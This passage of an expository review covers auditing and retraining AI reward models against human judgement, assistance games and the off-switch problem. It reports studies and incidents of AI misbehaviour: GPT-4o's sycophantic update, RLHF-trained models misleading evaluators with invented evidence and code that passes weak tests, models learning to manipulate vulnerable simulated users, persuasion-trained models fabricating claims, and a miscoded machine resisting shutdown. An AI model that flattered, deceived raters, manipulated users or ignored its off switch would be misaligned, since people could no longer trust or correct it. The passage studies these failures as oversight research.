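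If each judgement took an hour, as the professional comparisons in GDPval did on average, 1,300 of them would take one person about eight months. The counts also apply only to a single test at a planned time. A developer who wants to check the results every week can use the betting test on the random sample too, but will probably need more judgements before it raises an alarm.

Comparing two versions of a proxy takes far fewer human judgements, because both can score the same items. Suppose the versions choose different winners on 10% of pairs. They make the same choice on the other 90%, so only the disputed pairs need human judgements. If the old version is right on 65% of the disputed pairs, its overall agreement with people is 3 percentage points higher than the new version's, and about 70 judgements on disputed pairs are enough to detect this.

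### Correcting many AI scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) reduces the number of human judgements by combining them with a large number of AI scores. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of current outputs people would approve. An AI judge scores 10,000 outputs and approves 82% of them. People and the judge both assess another 300, chosen at random:

| | People approve | People reject |
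|---|---|---|
| AI judge approves | 201 | 39 |
| AI judge rejects | 12 | 48 |

The judge approves 80% of these 300 outputs and people approve 71%, so the judge's rate is 9 points too high. Subtracting 9 points from its 82% rate on the large set gives an estimate of 73%. This is higher than the 71% from people alone because the judge's higher rate on the large set suggests that the 300 outputs happened to be slightly worse than average.

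Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (D − b²)/m

where p is the judge's approval rate, n the number of outputs that only the judge scored, and m the number that people judged. D is the share of those m on which the judge and people disagree, and b is the judge's average bias. Here D is 0.17 and b is 0.09, so the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. People's judgements alone would give 2.6. The AI scores have made 300 human judgements worth about 370, which is a small gain from a judge that agrees with people 83% of the time.

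A refinement called PPI++ gives the AI scores only as much weight as they deserve. It starts from people's 71% and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rates on the large and small sets. The best λ in this example is 0.62, which gives 72.2% with a standard error of 2.2 points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human judgements the combination is worth:

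m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, and N is the total number of outputs. In the example ρ² is 0.32, so 300 human judgements combined with the judge's verdicts are about as informative as 430 human judgements alone. Arawjo's simulations suggest that an AI judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

The choice of correction also affects precision. An older method estimates how often the judge wrongly approves and wrongly rejects, then uses those error rates to correct its approval rate. On the example data it gives 75% with a standard error of 3.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the AI judge. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has the smaller variance in large samples. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested the older method on 56 pairings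 of one model with another as its judge. Even under favourable assumptions, it reduced the number of human labels needed in only six.

The correction is needed even when an AI judge agrees closely with people. When Arawjo tested for differences between groups using uncorrected AI scores on rating scales, false findings were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error. In one simulated example, a developer tests a new instruction that makes an assistant's feedback plainer and shorter. The AI judge agrees well with people overall, at 0.83, but its scores favour longer feedback and show no difference between the versions. When the scores are corrected with 15 human ratings per version, the plainer feedback is ahead by 1.43 points out of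 25.

PPI requires people to judge a random sample of outputs. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition and warns against using the same outputs to adjust the AI judge, since this would make its bias look smaller than it is. The human judgements also have to be recent. If the policy learns a habit that the AI judge scores highly and people don't, last year's 9-point correction will be too small. To use PPI to track a reward model's agreement with people, the developer needs a second AI judge that can predict where people will disagree with the reward model. Since AI judges share many errors, this may only slightly reduce the number of human judgements needed.

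### Rare errors and the choice of test items

Better proxies are harder to audit in one respect. Detecting that the error rate has doubled takes about 70 judgements if it rises from 10% to 20%, 790 if it rises from 1% to 2%, and 8,000 if it rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. When errors are rare, nearly every judgement confirms that the proxy was right. (A fall of a fixed number of points becomes easier to detect. A drop in agreement from 97% to 94% takes about 260 judgements, compared with 1,300 for one from 75% to 72%.)

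Wang, whose worst-case theorem rules out guarantees without labels, also studied how many labels an audit needs. If a model errs a share ε of the time, detecting miscalibration about as large as ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε labels. Measuring the calibration error to within δ is harder. With randomly chosen items the number of labels grows as

Lε/δ³

where L is the fastest rate at which the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes. The auditor has to measure the gap separately at many levels of confidence, and each level gets only a share of the labels. On 14,042 exam questions with an error rate of 16%, Wang calculates that calibration differences below about 0.03 are indistinguishable from noise. The corresponding figure for plain accuracy is 0.006. A developer who only needs to know how often people agree with the proxy can therefore manage with far fewer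 judgements than one who needs its probabilities to be right.

According to Wang, an auditor who chooses which confidence levels to test needs only about ε/δ² labels. For an error rate of 5%, a precision of 0.02 and L = 1, the two formulas give 6,250 and 125 labels, ignoring constant factors. The published proof has a gap. It assumes that accuracy and confidence can be nearly equal only over a narrow range, but L limits only how steeply the difference between them can change, so they could be nearly equal over a wide range. Wang's tests on the exam questions still support some advantage from choosing the items. With 2,000 chosen items, the typical error was between 0.008 and 0.009 for all three models, and it shrank faster with extra labels than under random selection. In one example, Wang estimates a roughly fivefold advantage, but the formulas there imply an error about 8.5 times smaller.

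Choosing which items people judge also helps to estimate ordinary error rates if the developer has some idea where the errors are. Suppose a proxy errs on 1% of outputs, and a warning sign such as disagreement between models flags 5% of outputs that contain 80% of the errors. The most efficient plan takes about 30% of the judgements from the flagged outputs and the rest from the others. The developer calculates an error rate for each group and weights it by the group's share of all outputs, 5% or 95%. About 390 judgements then give the same precision as 1,000 chosen at random. Judging only the flagged outputs would miss a fifth of the errors, along with any new kind that the warning sign doesn't detect.

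Dividing labels poorly among groups of answers can make an audit less accurate than simple random sampling. Choi, Kuai and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on exam questions, grouping its answers by stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each received labels in proportion to its size. A simple random sample would give an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did badly because most answers fell into a few groups, which then received too few labels.

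Agreement is similarly hard to measure for small groups of users. If a group supplies 5% of the outputs, a random sample has to be 20 times as large to measure agreement for that group as precisely as a sample drawn from the group alone. Sampling the group directly takes fewer outputs, but someone has to decide beforehand that the group matters.

An audit also goes out of date. By Wang's rule, if the error grows at a rate λ, a result accurate to within δ expires after δ/λ. Suppose agreement could fall by one point a month and the developer wants to catch a three-point fall. The developer then needs a full audit of 1,300 judgements every three months, or about 100 judgements a week.

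## Retraining on fresh judgements, and when those judgements mislead

When an audit shows that a reward model's scores match human judgements less well than they used to, the usual fix is to retrain it on new judgements. Theory and experiments both suggest that this helps, provided the new judgements are a good guide to what people want. A widely used AI system can make the judgements a worse guide, because its outputs can fool the people who judge them or change what those people prefer.

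### Why updating the proxy can work

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world. The person's utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent the attributes from all rising together. The person gives an AI agent a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the agent changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

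Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy mentions only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 2, the optimisation goes like this:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
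|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, the possible states that reach any given level of utility must form a bounded set, so that no attribute can grow forever without pushing utility below that level. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level.

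The recommendation example doesn't quite meet these conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it does. They assume that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but because the example limits the attributes' squares, lowering diversity below zero uses more resources. The loss therefore stops at 14.1. The theorem doesn't apply to Neth's example of happiness and beauty because beauty can't fall below 0. If it could fall to −1, the total would end at about 3.3, below its starting value of 4.

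In a second version of the model, the person checks the world at regular intervals and either replaces the proxy or switches the agent off. The person chooses the proxy by each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes. A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves utility at first, because the agent takes resources from attributes where they add less utility. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the person has to stop the agent or change the proxy.

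This guarantee holds only if the agent does not waste resources. Otherwise it could destroy diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The agent must also change the world only slightly between updates, and leave the person able to make them.

Even then, the guarantee can stop holding before the agent reaches the best state. If three attributes are at 3 and the fourth is at 8.5, utility is 17.5, but a proxy that includes only two attributes might raise those two while lowering the third. Updating the proxy leads to the best state if the agent can also hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, which is difficult when nobody has listed them.

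The model also takes for granted that the person sees the world accurately and always wants the same things.

### Experiments with repeated retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining on fresh judgements in language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million.

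Each of the four rounds began with the current policy writing pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating this kind of training. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The team then trained a new reward model on the choices and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning against it. They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

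| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds did best |
| Reward models used for scoring | Latest model, mean or lowest score of all models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Starting point for the policy | Original policy, latest policy, or a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point | The original policy was most reliable |

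When the team kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy each round, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from one round to the next. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, whichever comparisons the team used. Gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

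It evidently helped to use comparisons from a more recent policy, because the runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first round, which had the same amount of data. In the runs that kept every comparison, the final reward model had 4,000 of them, so its advantage could have come from quantity alone.

The gains shrink roughly as the √(ln M) rule predicts. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by 0.13, and the next two rounds add 0.07 and 0.05.

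Retraining the reward model did not reliably fix a policy that had already exploited the old one. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending improved steadily on average but could not recover the worst runs. A developer who retrains a reward model should therefore usually restart the policy too.

These were favourable conditions for retraining, because the gold model never changed its mind and its verdicts counted as correct by definition.

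### Which judgements to collect and which to keep

New comparisons should come mainly from the current policy, because it produces the outputs that the old reward model scores wrongly. In Wahi's five-output example, a sample of ten outputs from the original policy would include the overrated output e about 5% of the time, compared with about 98% for a sample of ten from the strongly optimised policy.

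High-scoring outputs deserve extra attention. Wolf and colleagues recount that an early reason for repeating the process was that reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, where they had few comparisons to learn from.

The same example suggests why old comparisons remain useful. The optimised policy almost never produces outputs a and b, so a reward model trained only on its outputs would learn almost nothing about them. But if training restarted from the original policy, 80% of outputs would initially be a or b.

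Old comparisons become harmful when people have changed their minds. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with this by giving each comparison less weight as it ages. If the present is time T, the training penalty for a comparison made at time t is multiplied by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. They apply the weights to DPO, and the same weights work for an ordinary reward model. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 time steps.

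Suppose people reversed their preferences 20 steps ago, and the developer has an equal number of comparisons from each of the last 100 steps. Without discounting, 80% of the data reflects the old preference. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the weight, so the model learns the new preference. If the reversal came only 10 steps ago, the last 10 steps carry about 40% of the weight, and the model still learns the old preference.

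Discounting has a price when nothing has changed. At γ = 0.95, the 100 steps of comparisons are worth about as much as 39 steps with equal weights. Son and colleagues derive a value of γ that balances the two risks:

γ = 1 − √(B / dT)

Here B is the total distance that preferences have moved, d is the number of features that describe them, and T is the number of time steps. In their simplest simulation the formula gives about 0.94, but any value from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy.

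They also fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on data in which one reward model had labelled the earlier comparisons and another the later ones. Discounting raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points over ordinary DPO when the change was large and recent, and matched ordinary DPO when preferences had not changed. When simulated opinion moved gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it.

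All of this drift was artificial. In one set of tests the team chose γ using the date of the change, which a real developer would have to discover. Asking raters the same questions again can reveal that date and show whether to keep old comparisons at full weight. If the raters' answers are steady, Wolf and colleagues' results support keeping everything. If their answers have moved in one direction, the developer can discount the old comparisons or, better, ask people again about the topics that moved.

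### Comparisons that say little about values

Comparisons can be recent and honest without showing what has changed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that language models took on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. "Value drift" here means a change in the model during training, not in people. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

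Most of the change in positions came from imitation training, in which a model copies example answers. Training one Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, within the first tenth of training. Later training on two popular preference datasets changed positions less. Bhatia and colleagues call this change minimal, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

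Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. A reward model learns little about values from such pairs, because anything a shared position adds to both scores cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The team then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produced no change, so informative pairs are not enough if the penalty is too strong. A developer who suspects that people's values have changed should ask them to compare answers that differ in those values, and may also have to replace the example answers the model imitates.

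Some comparisons may reflect no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives routine facts and standard greetings as likely cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Fresh judgements from a system's own users can make it worse, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update to the model in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

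OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data.

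OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. This can happen when a harmful habit appears only once its total reward passes a threshold. If flattery loses 3 points under the primary signal and each of two changes adds 2 points for it, flattery still loses 1 point overall with either change alone, but gains 1 point with both.

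OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |
| Experts who spent time talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

The experts had not identified sycophancy as such, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

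The user trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same evidence. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too. The expert testers compared the model with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, so their doubts were a more independent check.

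OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

An earlier experiment suggests that average ratings could hide worse behaviour. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A random audit of 100 users would include no vulnerable users about 13% of the time, and when it did include some, they would barely affect the average rating.

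### When people approve wrong answers

Training sometimes makes a model's mistakes harder to see, whereas users who enjoy flattery may at least know that they are being flattered. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems. The models were small by later standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

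For the reading task, the team trained one model against a general reward model based on public chatbot ratings, and another against a reward model trained for the task. For programming, the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with a few simple tests. The evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge each reading answer or 10 minutes for each program.

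| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Human verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before, and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained reading models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

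Retraining a reward model on such verdicts could make it worse. With the task-specific reward, people's judgements were less accurate than chance. Taking the majority verdict of three raters wouldn't help, because if each were independently wrong 58.5% of the time on every question, the majority would be wrong about 63% of the time.

A detection method based on a model's internal activity also did little better than chance on these programs, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

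*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) later found a similar pattern in newer models. It describes two Qwen3 models that were rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabrication also increased, on one test set from about one false claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Because the reward was for persuasion itself, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, but it does show that persuasiveness and dishonesty can increase together.

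### When the system changes the people

People can also come to approve an output because the system has changed what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a person by a mental state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person in state θ judges an action by a reward function R_θ, and the action may change θ.

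Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first, he would give this a score of −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

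A proxy that had always overrated conspiracy theories would disagree with Bob at the start and agree with him after his conversion, although the proxy hadn't changed. An audit would record a large improvement. Agreement can rise because the proxy has moved towards the people it models or because they have moved towards it, and the agreement figure is the same in both cases.

Retraining doesn't solve this problem, because the converted Bob would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. Freezing the proxy has its own drawback, since a system that keeps serving someone's old preferences may resist a change of mind that the person has good reason to make. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a weakness in each:

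| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person to improve them |
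| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often permits very little |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

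A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant serves this ambition by encouraging him to become one, but he then hates the life and no longer wants it.

The analysis also points to a problem with OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Doing so can discourage clickbait, which pleases people now but loses their trust later. But over a longer period, a system can also gain more by changing its users. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant could satisfy her more in the long run by soothing her worries about health until she is happy eating badly.

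People constantly change one another's preferences, and often welcome the result. A good teacher does it on purpose. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and point out that the mathematics of Bob's example could equally describe influence that most people would approve of. We therefore can't use the numbers to determine which influence is legitimate.

### Better judgements to retrain on

Developers can reduce these problems by telling people what the system did and, where possible, waiting for the consequences to appear before asking for a judgement. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines asking an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with hers. She sees the reservation and gives a thumbs-up, which she would not do if she knew how the assistant had got it. Her feedback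 in the moment could also reinforce an addiction that she would rather give up.

Wen and colleagues' results give some indirect support. When they trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The correct answers came from several people reading without a time limit, and programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, compared with the 2.4 that evaluators wrote in the pilot study. But a reward model can still learn imperfectly from careful judgements. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from evaluators who had no time limit, and the policy trained against it still became more misleading.

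Considered judgements are expensive, so a developer can collect quick ratings widely and correct them with a small random sample of considered ones, just as human judgements can correct an AI judge. The sample has to include answers that users did not rate, because people who press a thumbs-up button may differ from those who don't.

To find out whether the system has changed its users, a developer also needs judgements from people the system has not influenced. The most reliable approach is to choose a group at random before release, withhold the system from them, and later ask them and the users to judge the same items. Suppose a proxy agreed with people 75% of the time at launch, and a year later agrees with users 81% of the time and with the unexposed group 72% of the time. A developer who had only the users' judgements would think the proxy had improved. About 270 judgements from each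 group would give an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point gap between them.

Randomly assigning access to an AI system matters because people who avoid the system may have had different preferences all along. Random assignment becomes harder as the system spreads, since people without access still read its outputs and talk to its users. Judgements stored before release are a partial substitute, but comparing them with later judgements doesn't separate the system's influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

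When users exposed to a system judge differently from an unexposed group, the developer still has to decide which group's judgements to train on. The users' new judgements are better if a tutoring system has taught them to notice errors, but worse if it has taught them to expect praise. Asking people beforehand which kinds of influence they would welcome gives the developer some basis for choosing, and lets people object before the system has changed their minds.

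## Building a system that keeps asking

Audits and retraining work only if a developer keeps collecting fresh judgements from people. Another approach is to build a system that asks people itself whenever it is uncertain what they want. Most of the theory treats this as an assistance game. The theory explains why a machine that represents its own uncertainty would choose to ask, and why a machine with a drifted model may not.

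### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, that have the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the person knows, so the machine has to infer the goal from what the person says and does. Some early papers call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.

A policy trained against a reward model gains from anything that raises its score, including answers that fool the raters. In an assistance game, fooling the person earns no reward, because the reward depends on the person's actual goal, and ratings, orders and corrections are only evidence about that goal. This resembles Turner's distinction between valuing something and wanting a high rating for it. The machine also has a reason to ask questions, since a better idea of the goal leads to a higher reward.

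Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help a Minecraft player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next moves, and the assistant uses these predictions to search over possible futures and choose its actions. A simulated player finished 80% of the house in 158 actions with the assistant's help, compared with 71% in 200 actions without it. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single extra block, it removed the rest.

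The team had the plan of every training house, so they could calculate the true reward exactly. Nobody has anything equivalent for what people would approve of on reflection, so an assistant that pursues that goal has to rely on a learned model. The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave, or it will misread their corrections.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very simple assistance game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine has three options:

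- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the machine's beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the person decide. A person who judges correctly allows it when U is positive and switches the machine off when U is negative, so this option is worth E[max(U, 0)].

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so deferring is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the machine assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

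In this result, the machine defers because it treats the person's decision about whether to switch it off as evidence about U. If it treated being switched off as a random event, deferring would have no advantage over making the better choice itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results also fail when feedback isn't free. If asking has a downside, the machine has to use its own model to judge whether the answer is likely to be worth it.

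### How drift stops the questions

Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −20, and asking a person first subtracts 0.5. If the chance of +10 is p, the expected value of acting without asking is 10p − 20(1 − p). If the person judges correctly, the expected value of asking is 10p − 0.5, since the person blocks the action when it would do harm.

| Chance of +10 | Value of acting | Value of asking |
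|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the true chance) | −2.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 (the drifted model's estimate) | 9.7 | 9.4 |

A machine that uses the drifted estimate to decide whether to ask will act when it should ask. It gets −2 on average when it could have had 5.5, a loss of 7.5.

The machine asks only if the expected harm that a question would prevent, 20(1 − p), exceeds the penalty for asking, 0.5, so it stops asking once it puts the chance of harm at 2.5% or less. This rule is right if the estimate is accurate, because a machine that already knows what people want shouldn't keep interrupting them. But without fresh judgements, a well-founded estimate of p = 0.99 and a drifted one can look identical.

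Searching through options makes the problem worse. Suppose every option has a true 0.6 chance of being good, and the model estimates this correctly for 99% of options but puts the chance at 0.99 for the rest. A machine that considers only one option will wrongly act without asking 1% of the time. A machine that considers 100 options and picks the one it rates highest will do so 63% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 100 is overrated.

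Some language-model agents use a trigger of this kind. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to rate its uncertainty about a request from 0 to 1, and to ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. The prompt also instructs the agent to consider whether a real user would have an unstated preference. An agent that wrongly believes it knows the preference will still rate its uncertainty as low and continue without asking.

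*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models more fully. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answer under the different guesses, updates the weights, and estimates how much better the resulting action would be. It asks the question if the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

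In tests on planning household tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than a policy of always asking. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often determined that a question would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason.

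These results show that weighing the value of an answer can work much better than asking whenever a model is uncertain. But in REVOIR, language models also supply the guesses about what the user wants, the simulated answers and the estimates of how good each action would be. If none of the guesses includes what the user now wants, every simulated answer may lead to the same action. The method then assigns no value to asking, even though a real answer might have revealed what the guesses missed.

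### When people err or cannot see enough

People sometimes give the wrong answer, which makes asking them less valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has accurate information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Suppose people give the wrong verdict at a fixed rate in the earlier example. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic rule, under which errors are rarer when more is at stake.)

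| People's error rate | Value of asking when p is 0.6 | Machine stops asking when its estimate of p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 0.975 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.79 |

If the true chance of +10 is 0.6, asking is still far better than acting, even if people are wrong 30% of the time. But the machine has to estimate people's error rate, and that estimate can also be wrong. If it puts the chance of +10 at 0.9, it will ask people if it thinks they are wrong 10% of the time and ignore them if it thinks they are wrong 30% of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal how error-prone people are.

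*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot with a different objective, which is to preserve people's ability to reach their own goals. The paper predicts that the robot would ask for confirmation because it allows for human mistakes.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. They proved that the best possible machine follows every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a machine with an accurate model can do better than a strictly obedient one by working out what the person wants. In their simulations, the machine obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best.

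Even someone who reasons perfectly may lack information that the machine has. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that obtains code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
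| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks whether to run the code, the person has to decide without knowing whether it is older or newer. The person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The overall average is then 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run older code without asking and ask only about newer code, which raises the average to 1.75. Under this plan, the assistant acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

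If the assistant could say which type of code it had, the person would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. So a question must include the information people need to answer it. Garber and colleagues proved that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, the pair loses nothing by leaving every decision to the person. But they also found cases in which a partial improvement, either a better-informed person or a limited channel for messages, made the machine defer less often in the best joint plan, although the expected payoff never fell.

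### When the model leaves something out

A machine can also be uncertain about the wrong things. Suppose it assumes that people always prefer either longer answers or shorter ones, and it watches their choices to learn which. If someone who wants a medium-length answer asks for one, the order fits neither possibility, so the machine treats it as a mistake and writes a long or short answer. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a machine of this type follows an order only if some preference in its model would make that the best action.

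In simulations, machines learned from people's orders about which of ten options to choose, and the people cared about ten features of each option. Machines whose models lacked some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a machine that followed every order. Machines whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, but eventually learned to do as well as possible.

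*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can defeat the off switch. In its example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 1. The machine isn't told which value applies to the risky action, but can learn this from the person's orders. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine assigns the −50 outcome a value of 54.

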